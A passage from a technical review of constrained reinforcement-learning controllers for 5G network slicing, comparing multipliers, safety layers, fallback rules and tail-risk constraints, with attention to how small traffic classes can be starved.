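In one network with 50 pairs, the state-augmented controller met the required minimum for every receiver. Full-power transmission, an established scheduling rule and a conventionally trained neural network each left at least one receiver below it. In tests on new networks with up to 200 pairs, the state-augmented controller gave the worst-served users much higher rates than the alternatives did, but its mean rate was slightly lower. However, the reported minimum excludes the lowest 1% of user rates as outliers, and a small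 traffic class could fall entirely within that 1%.

One receiver's record shows the same kind of switching as in the two-class cell. Its transmitter used full power while the average rate was too low, then turned on and off to keep the average above the minimum without causing unnecessary interference. In another test, NaderiAlizadeh and colleagues stopped updating the multipliers partway through a run, and more users fell below the minimum.

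Unlike in the two-class cell, switching can be useful here. Two neighbouring transmitters that interfere strongly may both get better average rates by taking turns than by transmitting together, though their receivers still have to tolerate the gaps between turns.

In *Learning to Slice Wi-Fi Networks*, Uslu, Doostnejad and colleagues (2024) applied state augmentation to slicing itself and found it crucial for meeting the slices' service requirements, which were again long-run averages.

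### Predicting the starting multipliers

Multipliers that start at zero cause a delay like the one in telemetry's first eight intervals. Starting at 3.75 instead of 0.25 would have cut those eight intervals to one. In *A State-Augmented Approach for Learning Optimal Resource Management Decisions in Wireless Networks*, Uslu, NaderiAlizadeh and colleagues (2022) trained a second neural network to predict good starting values from long-term channel conditions. In a test with 12 pairs, both state-augmented versions met the minimum rate and the conventional methods did not. The version with predicted multipliers also reached good service sooner.

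Uslu, NaderiAlizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Fast State-Augmented Learning for Wireless Resource Allocation with Dual Variable Regression*, developed this into a fuller method. The second network now predicts the multipliers from the rates that users would get if everyone transmitted at full power. Users with low rates under those conditions tend to need high multipliers. The policy also trains on multipliers from simulated runs instead of arbitrary random values, so its training inputs are closer to those it will receive in use.

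In simulations with 100 pairs, prediction roughly halved the time the worst-served 1% and 5% of users took to come within 5–10% of the minimum rate. The controller still had to keep updating the multipliers, because freezing them at their best or average values produced fixed policies that did worse than continued switching.

The 2025 paper also counts failures within the 50 ms windows between multiplier updates. In some of these windows, a user's rate falls below the minimum even though its long-run average is high enough. Such failures generally become more common as the step size grows, but a very small step size delays adequate service. Uslu and colleagues recommend step sizes between 0.05 and 0.25 for their simulated network. A single window without service would far exceed the limit for traffic with a 5 ms delay budget.

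Another form of state augmentation tracks how much of a constraint's allowance the controller has used. According to *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026), an earlier method imposes an infinite penalty once the allowance runs out, to satisfy the constraint with probability one. The 2026 paper instead uses a bounded penalty, which makes it possible to prove limits on both lost reward and total violation.

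### What "zero violation" means in recent controllers

Some recent papers report almost no violations, but they measure different things. *Flexible RAN Slicing in Open RAN with Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zangooei, Golkarifard and colleagues, 2023) presented CMARS, an early multi-agent design. The controller in *SliceFed* (Mohammadi, Hashemi Natanzi and colleagues, 2026) divides capacity in several neighbouring cells. The controller in *SLA-Safe Energy Control for AI-Native NG-RAN Using Stability-Aware Constrained PPO* (Kumar, 2026) puts cells to sleep to save energy. All three controllers ran only in simulation.

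| Controller | What the constraint limits | Reported violations |
|---|---|---|
| CMARS | Expected discounted violations, counted in 50 ms windows | Negligible after training |
| SliceFed | Expected number of late URLLC packets per 1 ms slot | Effectively zero, averaged over five random seeds |
| Kumar's energy controller | Expected total cost over 500 one-second intervals | 0.72% in normal traffic and zero in heavy traffic, averaged over five random seeds |

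**CMARS** gives each slice its own agent. At each step, the agents take turns in random order, claiming PRBs from what is left. They try to use as few PRBs as possible while keeping each slice's violations within a limit. The discount factor is 0.4, so violations more than about a quarter of a second ahead hardly count. A long outage is therefore much harder to offset with earlier good service than it is under CLARA's limits.

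In tests with 12 or 18 slices, CMARS had on average 50% fewer violations than earlier learned methods and used 9% more PRBs. When slices joined and left during the test, it had only 8% fewer violations but used 19% fewer PRBs. Zangooei and colleagues don't break the violations down by slice, so one small slice could account for many of those that remain. They acknowledge that no controller can guarantee service to an unexpectedly large number of slices and propose admission control as the next step.

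**SliceFed** puts a PPO agent in each of seven cells. The agents train separately, and a server averages their neural networks so that they can learn from one another without sharing raw data. Each cell has ten users, and an average of four URLLC packets arrive per millisecond, with a deadline of 1 ms. Multipliers set the penalties for late URLLC packets, interference with other cells and allocating more capacity than exists.

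Because the number of late packets can never be negative, an average of exactly zero would mean that no packet was late in any slot. This is much stronger than telemetry's average guarantee. But Mohammadi and colleagues report a mean that is "effectively zero" and an on-time share of approximately 1. At four packets per millisecond, even 99.9% on time would leave four late packets every second. The results do not establish the 99.999% reliability that some URLLC services need.

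They also do not show how much the multipliers helped, because the reward already included a penalty for poor service and Mohammadi and colleagues did not test the same agents without multipliers. Dividing capacity equally among the three slices also delivered URLLC packets reliably and earned a slightly higher reward. Dividing it in proportion to queue length did much worse, with about 40% of URLLC packets late.

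Meanwhile, SliceFed's broadband queue grew steadily. Mohammadi and colleagues consider this acceptable because broadband can tolerate delay, but a queue that keeps growing eventually exceeds any delay limit. Broadband had no constraint of its own, so the multipliers would not have stopped the growth.

**Kumar's controller** decides every second whether each of seven cells stays active or enters light or deep sleep. A cell in deep sleep uses 30% of the energy and has 35% of the capacity of an active cell. Multipliers limit delay, lost throughput and SLA violations.

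Compared with keeping every cell active, the controller saved 41.4% of the energy in normal traffic, 10.5% in heavy traffic, and 22.9% in a heavy-traffic pattern absent from its training. The violations occurred in normal traffic, perhaps because light demand leads the controller to put more cells to sleep. PPO without constraints saved more energy in normal traffic but violated the SLA 84% of the time.

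A simple rule based on load thresholds did better on several of these measures. It had no reported violations in any scenario and saved 57% of the energy in normal traffic, although it switched cells between modes more often. A version designed to switch less often saved more energy in normal traffic, with a violation rate of 0.08%. The learned controller used the least energy in the heavy traffic it had trained on, but only by a small margin.

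The zeros in heavy traffic are averages rounded to four decimal places. Since a violation rate cannot be negative, there were few, if any, failures of the kind that Kumar measured. But Kumar measured delay and throughput for the whole network, with no separate traffic classes. If a class that carried 1% of the traffic lost all its service, total throughput would fall by only 1%, which might not count as a violation.

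The results also depended on the training traffic. Another version, which Kumar trained only on normal traffic, violated the SLA 0.04% of the time in normal traffic and 47% of the time in heavy traffic.

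## Constraints enforced at every decision: reserved shares, SafeSlice and fallback controllers

Barriers and multipliers change what a controller learns, but neither blocks a bad action when the controller chooses it. In the two-class cell, telemetry received no service for eight intervals while its multiplier rose. Engineers can instead put a check between the controller and the base station, so that only allocations that pass the check take effect.

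### Minimum, maximum and dedicated shares

The simplest check is a reserved share of PRBs. 3GPP's slice model provides three ratios, each a percentage of the cell's PRBs, which Cheng, D'Oro and colleagues (2024), in *ORANSlice*, explain as follows:

- The **dedicated ratio** belongs to the slice alone, even when the slice has nothing to send.
- The **minimum ratio** is a share that the slice gets before others, but only while its users have data waiting.
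- The **maximum ratio** is an upper limit on the slice's share.

ORANSlice is open-source software that adds slices to a 5G base station. Its scheduler first divides PRBs among slices according to these ratios, then among the users within each slice. The 2024 version supports the minimum and maximum ratios but not yet the dedicated one.

The team tested it on two radio testbeds and in a simulator. When one device had a connection on each of two slices and neither slice had a minimum, both connections got similar rates. When a second device joined one slice, the rate on the other fell to about 1 Mb/s. That rate rose again when the team gave the slice a minimum of 80%, and fell when they lowered the minimum to 40%. The first drop was not starvation, because the slice had no guarantee at the time.

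An xApp can change these ratios while the network is running. A learned controller allowed to lower a slice's minimum could therefore remove the protection, so an operator should leave the minimum out of the controller's list of actions.

### What a reservation protects and what it costs

Reserving a minimum number of PRBs does not guarantee a minimum throughput. When telemetry's signal halves in the two-class cell, its 10 reserved PRBs carry only half of its guaranteed 1 Mb/s. Telemetry starves even though the base station still honours the reservation, and a report on PRB shares does not reveal the shortfall.

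The operator could reserve 20 PRBs to allow for the weaker signal. The table shows telemetry's rate and then broadband's, in Mb/s, if the controller gives telemetry only its reservation. Telemetry sends 1 Mb/s except in the last column.

| Reservation for telemetry | Normal signal | Signal halved | Telemetry silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 PRBs, dedicated | 1 and 45 | 0.5 and 45 | 0 and 45 |
| 10 PRBs, minimum | 1 and 45 | 0.5 and 45 | 0 and 50 |
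| 20 PRBs, dedicated | 1 and 40 | 1 and 40 | 0 and 40 |
| 20 PRBs, minimum | 1 and 45 | 1 and 40 | 0 and 50 |

A minimum of 20 PRBs meets the guarantee in both signal conditions, and broadband loses capacity only when telemetry uses those PRBs. A dedicated share of the same size takes 5 Mb/s from broadband in normal conditions and 10 Mb/s when telemetry is silent. According to Cheng and colleagues, 3GPP and the O-RAN Alliance chose the sharing model as their reference because it wastes less. A dedicated share has PRBs free the moment a burst arrives, but that probably matters only for the tightest delay budgets.

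Even minimum shares limit how many slices a cell can support, because an operator cannot promise the same PRBs to two slices at once. Six slices with minimums of 20% each would need 120% of the cell.

A floor also limits the damage from faulty devices. If the telemetry devices send 8 Mb/s by mistake, a floor of 20 PRBs gives them 2 Mb/s and leaves 40 Mb/s for broadband, whereas a weight of 6 gave them 80 PRBs.

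*PSASlicing* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) uses a floor that changes with the signal. The controller divides the guaranteed rate by the lowest rate that a PRB is likely to carry, which it estimates from the current signal and the worst expected fluctuation. In the two-class cell, if a PRB's rate might drop by 0.02 Mb/s, telemetry gets 1 / 0.08 = 12.5 PRBs, rounded up to 13. After the signal halves, it gets 1 / 0.03, or 34 PRBs after rounding up. Telemetry can still fall below its guaranteed rate if the estimate is too high, and meeting a minimum rate does not prevent long delays.

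### SafeSlice's reward

A safety layer can check delay directly. Every 100 ms, the controller in *SafeSlice* (Nagib, Abou-Zeid and Hassanein, 2025) divides a simulated base station's capacity of 150 Mb/s among video, voice and virtual-reality (VR) gaming. The limits on average delay are 12 ms for video, 20 ms for voice, and either 10 or 5 ms for VR.

The reward handles the long-run limits. Half of it is for leaving capacity unused and half for keeping delays low:

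*R* = 0.5 × (1 − *u*) + 0.5 × Σ *W*ₛ / (1 + exp(*c*₁(*l*ₛ − *c*₂))).

Here *u* is the share of capacity in use, *l*ₛ is a slice's average delay and *W*ₛ is its weight. The fraction is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that falls from 1 to 0 as delay grows. *Toward Safe and Accelerated Deep Reinforcement Learning for Next-Generation Wireless Networks* (Nagib, Abou-zeid and Hassanein, 2022) used an earlier form of this reward. In both papers *c*₂ is the acceptable delay and *c*₁ sets how early the penalty begins.

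With *c*₂ = 10 ms and *c*₁ = 1, a delay of 8 ms scores 0.88, 10 ms scores 0.5 and 12 ms scores 0.12, so the agent loses reward before it breaks the limit. But 20 ms and 40 ms both score almost zero, so this reward, like *REAL*'s, gives little incentive to improve once delay is far above the limit.

The two halves of the reward can also conflict. Suppose a slice either gets full service or fails completely. Serving it adds 0.5 × *W*ₛ to the reward and subtracts 0.5 times the share of capacity it uses, so the reward rises only if the slice's weight is larger than that share.

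Voice easily passes this test, because even 152 callers, the highest average in the simulation, need less than 0.5% of the cell's capacity. VR may fail it, because the traffic traces imply roughly 19 to 42 Mb/s per player, so three players could fill about 85% of the cell. A reward for saving capacity can therefore favor starving the class that carries the most bits, unlike the reward in the two-class cell, which favored starving the class that carried few.

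### Replacing an unsafe allocation

The safety layer handles the limits that must hold in every 100 ms window. CLARA also replaced unacceptable allocations with the nearest acceptable one, but *SafeSlice* describes the procedure in much more detail:

1. The agent proposes a share for each slice.
2. A prediction model made of decision trees estimates the average delay that would result. Its inputs are each slice's share of recent traffic, the proposed allocation and the last measured delay.
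3. If the prediction is within the limits, the allocation takes effect.
4. Otherwise, the layer runs the model on the other possible allocations and keeps those that it predicts to be safe. It then chooses the one closest to the proposal.

Distance here is Euclidean, the square root of the summed squared differences between the shares. The rule is meant to stay close to the agent's efficient choice, but it can disadvantage a small slice.

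Suppose the agent proposes 60% for VR, 30% for video and 10% for voice, but VR needs 70%. Taking 5 points from each of the other slices gives a squared distance of 100 + 25 + 25 = 150, while taking all 10 points from video gives 200. The layer therefore chooses the equal cut, which takes a sixth of video's share and half of voice's. It avoids this cut only if it also checks voice's delay and predicts a breach.

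### Four test conditions

Nagib and colleagues first trained the agents offline, then let them continue learning for 10,000 steps in four conditions:

- familiar traffic and the familiar VR limit of 10 ms;
- familiar traffic and a stricter limit of 5 ms;
- new traffic and the familiar limit;
- new traffic and the stricter limit.

Nagib and colleagues compared SafeSlice with plain A2C, a standard reinforcement learning method, using the same reward but no safety layer. A2C broke the long-run delay limit in all four conditions. They conclude that including constraints in the reward is not enough. The reward's preference for unused capacity may partly explain A2C's violations, since A2C used the least capacity of all the controllers.

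The other main baseline, SAC-Lagrangian, used multipliers and performed well in familiar conditions but poorly when the traffic or the limit changed. It also used slightly more capacity than SafeSlice. SafeSlice stayed within the long-run limit and had far fewer violations in individual windows than either baseline. At best, it reduced these violations by 93.24%, average delay by 83.23% and resource use by 22.13%.

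These are the largest differences from any baseline, not averages over the tests. A 93.24% reduction still leaves about 7% of the baseline's violations. If the baseline had failed in 50% of windows, SafeSlice would have failed in about 3.4%.

SafeSlice may also have had a data advantage, because its prediction model was trained on the whole simulated dataset and the agents on only part of it. The model's training data may therefore have included traffic that was new to the agents.

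### A prediction error almost as large as the limit

The prediction model had a root-mean-square error of 4.42 ms, and the stricter VR limit was 5 ms. If the errors follow a normal distribution with this spread, an allocation with a predicted delay of 4 ms has about a 41% chance of exceeding 5 ms. To be 95% sure of staying below 10 ms, the layer would have to accept only predictions below 2.7 ms, and no prediction would be low enough to give the same confidence for the 5 ms limit.

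The selection rule makes this worse because the safe allocation nearest to an unsafe proposal will often be just inside the limit. SafeSlice has no safety margin, so even a small error there leads to a breach.

However, the error near 5 ms may differ from the overall figure. The model explained 94% of the variance in delay, which implies that delays in the test data had a standard deviation of about 18 ms, compared with about 14 ms if they had been spread evenly over their range of 0 to 50 ms. Many delays were therefore close to one end of the range, and the average error is a poor guide to accuracy near the limit. Nagib and colleagues also tried a perfect prediction model and report that SafeSlice came very close to its performance, though they give no figures. They found more violations with the stricter limit and suggest prediction error as a possible cause.

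The team also trained and tested the model in the same kind of simulation, so its errors would probably be larger on a real network. Liu, Choi and Han (2021), in *Constraint-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Resource Orchestration in Mobile Networks*, compared a simulation-trained slicing controller's performance in the simulator and on a laboratory testbed. About 90% of application delays were below 0.73 seconds in the simulator, but only 62% were on the testbed.

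### Whose delay did SafeSlice check?

*SafeSlice* defines its procedure for any number of slices, each with its own limit. But in the experiments the cost was the average delay of VR users alone, and the published delay and violation results cover only the VR slice.

VR is a minority class by number of users, with one to three players on average, but it carries most of the traffic. Voice has the most users and the least traffic. The results don't show whether voice and video stayed within their limits when the layer gave more capacity to VR. Voice's delay would have been especially useful to report because of how the distance rule treats small shares.

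The average can also hide failures within a slice. If one VR player has a delay of 1 ms and another 8 ms, the slice averages 4.5 ms and passes the 5 ms test.

### Learning behind a safety check

A check on every decision can make it harder for the agent to improve. If the check corrects many different proposals to the same allocation, the agent gets the same result for each and cannot learn which was better.

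The 2021 paper by Liu, Choi and Han presents SafeSlicing, which is a different system from SafeSlice. It caps the slices' combined use of any resource at 80%, leaving the rest for ordinary users, and guarantees each slice at least 6% so that it stays active. A neural network, trained beforehand, converts every proposal into an allocation within these bounds and spreads different proposals over the whole permitted range.

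On the testbed, this conversion gave lower delays and used fewer resources than either choosing the nearest permitted allocation or cutting excess requests back to the limit. SafeSlicing used 34.3% of the resources and never exceeded the 80% cap, while a controller with fixed penalties used 47.1% and exceeded the cap 12.4% of the time.

SafeSlicing enforces only the capacity limit at every decision. It uses multipliers to constrain delay as a long-run average. The reported delay of 0.60 seconds, exactly at the limit, is also an average over the three slices, so one slice could have exceeded the limit.

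### Handing control to a rule

Another safeguard is to keep a reliable rule-based controller in reserve. *OnSlicing* (Liu, Choi and Han, 2021) gives each slice a learning agent that tries to use as few resources as possible, and switches to a slower, more generous rule when a breach of the SLA seems likely. Later papers still use this method as a point of comparison.

The agent makes 96 decisions a day, one for every 15 minutes. Each has a cost between 0 and 1, the fraction by which the slice misses its target. The SLA allows an average cost of 5%, or a daily total of 4.8. The rule takes over for the rest of the day if

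cost so far + μ + ησ ≥ 4.8,

where μ is the predicted cost of using the rule until midnight, σ is the uncertainty of that prediction and η is a setting for caution. Unlike SafeSlice, this method switches earlier when its prediction is uncertain.

The switch protects a daily budget rather than every moment. If the rule is predicted to add no cost, the agent can fail completely for four intervals, or one hour, without triggering the switch.

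The budget is also far too loose for one of the tested slices, which carries short remote-control messages and needs 99.999% reliability. Under the paper's general cost formula, 95% reliability gives a cost of just under 0.05. The slice could therefore lose about 5% of its messages all day, 5,000 times the permitted loss, without breaking the SLA as OnSlicing defines it.

The table shows results from the OnSlicing testbed, which had three phones and three slices. OnRL, which the OnSlicing team adapted to slicing, is an earlier learning method that also has a rule-based backup.

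| Controller | Average resource use | SLA violations |
|---|---|---|
| OnSlicing | 20.19% | 0.00% |
| OnRL | 23.08% | 15.40% |
| Rule-based controller | 52.18% | 0.00% |
| Controller based on a mathematical model | 59.04% | 3.13% |

OnSlicing matched the rule's record while using 61% fewer resources. Violations were also rare during learning on the testbed, at 0.06%, whereas an agent with a fixed penalty exceeded 30%. But OnSlicing's agents had first learned to imitate the rule, and they also used multipliers, so these results can't be attributed to the switch alone. OnRL's result shows that a backup is not enough by itself.

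Liu, Choi and Han (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Network Slicing*, tested the switch separately. SLA violations were as high as 15% without it and about 1% with it.

A fallback has to be fast and fit within the cell's capacity. Nagib and colleagues object that OnSlicing's rule searches over many settings, which is too slow for real-time control. The rule also used more than twice the resources of the learned policy, so if several slices fall back during the same busy hour, the cell may not have enough capacity for all of them.

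### Staying close to a safe policy

PSASlicing limits how far the agent may depart from a safe policy, without switching between the two. Every 50 ms, the safe policy would give each slice enough PRBs to clear its whole queue. The agent proposes an allocation that uses fewer PRBs, and the system moves it towards the safe one if the two are too far apart. The permitted distance depends on the delays so far and is larger when performance has been good.

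This limits delay relative to the safe policy. With the settings in the experiments, accumulated delay may reach three times that of the safe policy, plus an allowance for each interval. Whether this satisfies an SLA depends on how far below the SLA's limit the safe policy keeps delay.

Yin and colleagues tested the method in an emulator based on measurements from a 5G testbed. Three slices had delay limits of 30, 50 and 100 ms, and PSASlicing broke none of them. SafeSlicing also broke none but used 17% to 32% more resources, depending on the slice. EdgeSlicing, which only penalises violations in its reward, broke the limits 3.7%, 2.6% and 0.5% of the time. Each slice carried 28 to 51 Mb/s, so the test did not include a very small class.

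### Blocking listed actions

*FAROS* (Eftekhari, Mortazavi and colleagues, 2026) uses a list of forbidden actions. Each of three agents controls one group of traffic and can raise or lower the group's resources by 10%, switch the scheduling rule, do both, or change nothing. FAROS classes a state as risky when it forecasts poor service or when a separate risk score is high. In risky states it blocks any action that reduces resources, and if recent forecasts have been unreliable, it also blocks doing nothing.

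In the simulations, agents in risky states proposed a forbidden reduction 16.79% of the time, and FAROS carried out none of these reductions. Eftekhari and colleagues stress that this follows from the rule and isn't evidence that the agents learned to act safely. It also doesn't show that service was good, and about 9% of the groups that started in a risky state had not recovered within ten steps.

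With the same agents, blocking only the reductions still raised the recovery rate from 66% to 81%. The complete system, which also compares the agent's top three choices and may replace the first, reached 91%. But a fixed rule with a few thresholds reached 98% and also earned a higher reward. The rule used the same thresholds and forecasts as FAROS, and the simulator may have suited the rule particularly well. Even so, the experiment gives no reason to prefer the learned controller.

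The block also depends on recognising risky states in time. In a separate test, a detector that combined the forecast with the risk score missed 67% of the cases in which service fell below the threshold within three steps. Its false alarm rate was about 2%.

### When no allocation is safe

SafeSlice chooses from the allocations that it predicts to be safe, but its published procedure has no rule for when it predicts that none are safe. This could easily happen with three VR players and a 5 ms limit. The engineer who implements the procedure would decide which slice loses service in that case.

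PSASlicing reduces all allocations by the same proportion when their total exceeds the cell's capacity, so a slice with a long queue can push a small one below its floor. If broadband requests 100 PRBs in the two-class cell and telemetry requests 10, both get 91% of their request. Telemetry then receives 0.91 Mb/s and starves, although the cell had enough capacity to meet telemetry's guarantee. A safer method would first give every slice its floor, then divide what is left.

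*OnSlicing* also criticises proportional cuts. It uses a multiplier for each resource's capacity limit, so that agents reduce their requests when the total exceeds the limit. Each agent considers the predicted harm to its own slice, measured against that slice's target as in *REAL*.

When FAROS has blocked all of an agent's top three choices in a risky state, it switches the scheduling rule instead. Its simulator has no shared limit on PRBs, so one group can gain resources without another losing any, and the experiment cannot show one class starving another. In a real cell at full capacity, with every slice in a risky state, the block would forbid all reductions and leave no PRBs for an increase. A slice that was already starving would keep starving until another slice's forecast improved.

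## Rare failures: tail constraints and agents that bargain over capacity

SafeSlice's safety layer checks average delay, and multipliers usually keep an average within its limit. But some classes, such as high-voltage electricity distribution, need nearly every packet to arrive on time, with at most one in 100,000 late or lost.

Failures this rare barely change the average. Suppose a packet normally takes 2 ms but occasionally takes 60 ms, and the guarantee allows one slow packet in 100,000. At that rate, the mean delay is 2.0006 ms. If one packet in 1,000 is slow, failures are 100 times as common as the guarantee allows, but the mean is only 2.06 ms.

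### Percentiles, chance constraints and CVaR

A chance constraint limits how often a failure may happen:

Pr(delay > *D*) ≤ ε,

where *D* is the deadline and ε is the permitted share of late packets. A percentile constraint puts the same limit another way: the delay at the (1 − ε) percentile must not exceed *D*. With a deadline of 5 ms and ε = 0.00001, both mean that 99.999% of packets arrive within 5 ms.

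Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst x% of outcomes, for a chosen x. If 98 of 100 packets take 2 ms and the other 2 take 60 ms, the mean delay is 3.16 ms, but the CVaR for the worst 2% is 60 ms.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean delay | (98 × 2 + 2 × 60) / 100 | 3.16 ms |
| 95th percentile | the 95th packet in order of delay | 2 ms |
| CVaR of the worst 5% | (2 × 60 + 3 × 2) / 5 | 25.2 ms |
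| Packets later than 10 ms | 2 of 100 | 2% |

This class would meet an SLA that allows 5% of packets to take longer than 10 ms, but it would fail a 10 ms limit on the CVaR of the worst 5%. CVaR is never lower than the matching percentile, so the same limit on CVaR is at least as strict.

A CVaR limit also depends on how long the slowest packets take, whereas a chance constraint depends only on how many packets miss the deadline. If the slow packets take 600 ms instead of 60, the CVaR rises to 241.2 ms, but the 95th percentile and the share of late packets do not change. If they take 20 ms, the CVaR falls to 9.2 ms, although the same two packets still miss the deadline. A chance constraint suits a control signal that is useless after its deadline. CVaR is better for a service such as video, where a long delay does more harm than a short one.

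Hussain, Gurer and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Safe Hierarchical Learning for Robust eMBB-URLLC Resource Allocation in O-RAN*, use a standard formula for CVaR that is convenient for training. For the worst 5% of 100 packets, it is the smallest possible value of

ζ + (total delay in excess of ζ) / 5,

where ζ can be any number. With ζ = 2 ms, this gives 2 + (2 × 58) / 5 = 25.2 ms, and every other ζ gives a higher result.

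Engineers have to calculate all of these measures separately for each class. If the 100 packets belong to a small class and a large class sends another 9,900 that take 2 ms each, the CVaR of the worst 5% of the combined traffic is only 2.23 ms.

### How many packets it takes to measure a rare failure

An operator can estimate a failure rate *p* by counting failures among *n* packets. If failures are independent, the standard error is about 1/√(*np*) of the rate, so reducing it to 10% requires *np* = 100, or about 100 observed failures. At 1 failure in 100,000 packets, that takes about 10 million packets, or 28 hours at 100 packets a second.

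An operator needs less evidence to show that the failure rate is probably within its limit. If all *n* packets arrive on time, the operator can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/*n*. For a limit of 1 in 100,000, this requires 300,000 packets without a failure, or 50 minutes of traffic.

Both figures are far too low if failures are correlated, as they often are over radio, where a deep fade or a full queue can delay many packets in a row. Suppose each fade delays 100 packets. The operator then needs to see 100 fades rather than 100 late packets, which takes a billion packets, or about 116 days. At the permitted failure rate, a fade would occur about once every 28 hours, so 50 minutes without a failure would be very weak evidence that the rate is being met.

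### Rewarding packets that arrive on time

A mean delay can meet its target while a quarter of the packets are late. *Percentile-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning and Reward Based Personalization* (Tehrani and Alsoliman, 2025) compared two agents that decided once a second how many PRBs to request for a slice. One earned its highest reward when the mean delay was 5 ms. The other's goal was to use as few PRBs as possible while delivering 90% of packets within 5 ms. The table gives results from a simulation with changing traffic.

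| Controller | Average PRBs | Packets within 5 ms | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile-based agent | 56.2 | 89% | 3.01 ms |
| Mean-based agent | 54.8 | 75% | 4.86 ms |
| Rule that reacts to the recent share of late packets | 54.7 | 78% | 4.47 ms |
| Fixed share for average traffic | 60 | 72% | 6.03 ms |
| Fixed share for peak traffic | 120 | 100% | 1.11 ms |

The percentile-based agent used only 1.4 more PRBs than the mean-based one but cut late packets from 25% to 11%. It still missed its target by one percentage point. Only the fixed share sized for peak traffic met the target, but it used more than twice as many PRBs.

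A reward based on the share of punctual packets can also push a controller towards starvation. Tehrani and Alsoliman found that below a certain number of PRBs, every packet was late. Within that range, requesting more PRBs lowered the reward without making any packets punctual, so the agent learned to request none.

The same could happen in the two-class cell. If telemetry steadily sends 1 Mb/s and has 9 PRBs, which carry 0.9 Mb/s, its queue grows until every packet is late. By this measure, 9 PRBs are no better than none, and the controller can raise total throughput by taking them away. To prevent this, Tehrani and Alsoliman reshaped their reward so that an agent below its target gains by requesting more capacity.

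Zhang, Liu and Wang (2025), in *A Hybrid Reinforcement Learning Framework for Hard Latency Constrained Resource Scheduling*, simulate a base station that discards packets that miss a hard deadline. The reward is the total data, across all users, in packets that arrive complete and on time. They argue that a separate constraint is unnecessary because, if all packets have the same size and deadline, maximising this reward also minimises the share of late packets.

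The argument applies to all users together, not to each user. It also depends on equal packet sizes, but in one of the tests users' average packet sizes ranged from 22 to 82 kilobits. A packet delivered on time to a user with the largest packets earned about 3.7 times the reward of one for a user with the smallest, who also had the tightest deadline. The reward is therefore still a form of total throughput. The published results combine all users, so they do not show whether users with small packets lost service.

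Zhang and colleagues also tried a version that maximised ordinary throughput while limiting late packets to 1%. After 130 rounds of training, it had not converged and still exceeded the limit. The version without a constraint lost fewer packets and delivered more data on time. Longer training might have changed the result. The 1% limit also applied to all users combined, so it would not have protected a small class either.

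### Costs for the worst-served users

In November 2026, Hussain and colleagues published a controller that combines tail costs with a safety layer. They tested it in a simulated cell with 24 PRBs, six URLLC users and eight broadband users. The traffic settings imply that URLLC contributed only about 2.5% of the offered bits. The SLA allowed at most 5% of URLLC packets to take longer than 5 ms and required an average of at least 2 Mb/s for every broadband user.

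An rApp sets URLLC's share of PRBs and power once a second. Every 10 ms, one xApp assigns URLLC's PRBs to individual users and another assigns the rest to broadband users. The cost that the rApp minimises includes mean URLLC delay, total broadband throughput and the amount by which late packets exceed 5%. Three further terms look at the tails:

- the share of late packets among the worst-served third of URLLC users;
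- the shortfall of the two broadband users furthest below 2 Mb/s;
- the shortfall in the worst 5% of broadband users' half-millisecond slots.

The broadband shortfalls are squared, so one user with nothing counts as much as four users with half their guaranteed rate. At the published weights, cutting off one broadband user raises the second of these terms as much as losing 5.3 Mb/s of total throughput. This is a strong incentive not to cut anyone off in a cell that carries about 26 Mb/s, but it is only one term in a weighted sum. The URLLC xApp also has a multiplier on late packets.

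For every URLLC user, the safety layer calculates the rate needed to clear the queue in time, with one margin for unexpected traffic and another for a weaker signal than predicted. If a user would fall short of that rate, the layer moves as few PRBs as possible, and at most two, from broadband to URLLC. It takes them first from the broadband users who need the least additional data to reach their own guarantee. If URLLC has capacity to spare and a broadband user is short, the layer can move up to four PRBs from URLLC to broadband.

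When no allocation passes, this layer makes the transfers within the two-PRB limit that most reduce URLLC's total shortfall. SafeSlice has no rule for this case.

Hussain and colleagues compared the controller with three learned methods and two fixed rules that reserve half the PRBs for URLLC. They adapted the learned methods to their own cell, so the results may not show how the original versions would perform.

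| Controller | Late URLLC packets | Late packets, worst URLLC user | Total broadband (Mb/s) | Worst broadband user (Mb/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hussain and colleagues | 1.35% | 4.84% | 26.16 | 2.52 |
| Two-timescale slicing | 7.03% | 11.59% | 29.83 | 2.34 |
| Fixed rule, proportional fairness | 3.73% | 7.57% | 23.92 | 1.87 |
| Fixed rule, users below 2 Mb/s first | 3.73% | 7.57% | 22.56 | 1.95 |
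| SafeSlice, adapted | 4.22% | 8.41% | 6.05 | 0.48 |
| Joint DRL | 30.08% | 89.68% | 8.75 | 0.00 |

Two-timescale slicing had the highest total throughput, but it violated the URLLC limit. Joint DRL is designed to maximize total broadband throughput but achieved little. It also delivered almost 90% of its worst URLLC user's packets late and gave its worst broadband user no throughput. Unlike Joint DRL, SafeSlice had low broadband rates because its reward favors unused capacity, and it left 37% of the PRBs idle.

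The new controller met both targets on average and in 84% of the six-second runs, compared with 42.5% of runs for the best baseline. With a lighter load, the fixed rules did slightly better, meeting both targets in 85% of runs against the new controller's 81%. All the new controller's failures at that load were URLLC failures, and the rApp had chosen its minimum URLLC share in 87% of periods. The controller had cut the reserve too far, at a load where an operator might expect a small class to be safest.

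### Which class the tail costs protect

In a separate set of test conditions, Hussain and colleagues also removed parts of the controller one at a time. Without the safety layer, the share of late URLLC packets rose from 2.64% to 7.06%. The layer moved an average of 1.33 PRBs every 10 ms and reduced broadband throughput by about 8%.

The tail costs helped broadband users, but more URLLC packets were late with them. Removing them all cut late URLLC packets from 2.64% to 2.11%, and the worst URLLC user's late packets from 8.65% to 5.66%. In a larger set of tests, the tail costs raised the share of runs that met both targets from 74% to 84.75%, almost entirely because fewer broadband users fell below 2 Mb/s. When Hussain and colleagues made URLLC bursts 50% heavier, 11.54% of URLLC packets were late with the tail costs and 7.98% without them.

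Two classes with tail costs therefore still compete for the same PRBs. In this cell, the tail costs mainly helped the large class, and under heavy load this left the small class worse off. An engineer who adds a CVaR term for each class has to check which classes the combined terms protect.

The safety layer's traffic forecasts were also less reliable at the start of a burst, when they matter most for URLLC. The margin should cover every URLLC user's traffic in at least 90% of intervals. It did so in 90.64% of intervals overall, but in only 72.29% at the start of a burst. Errors clustered like this can delay many packets in a row.

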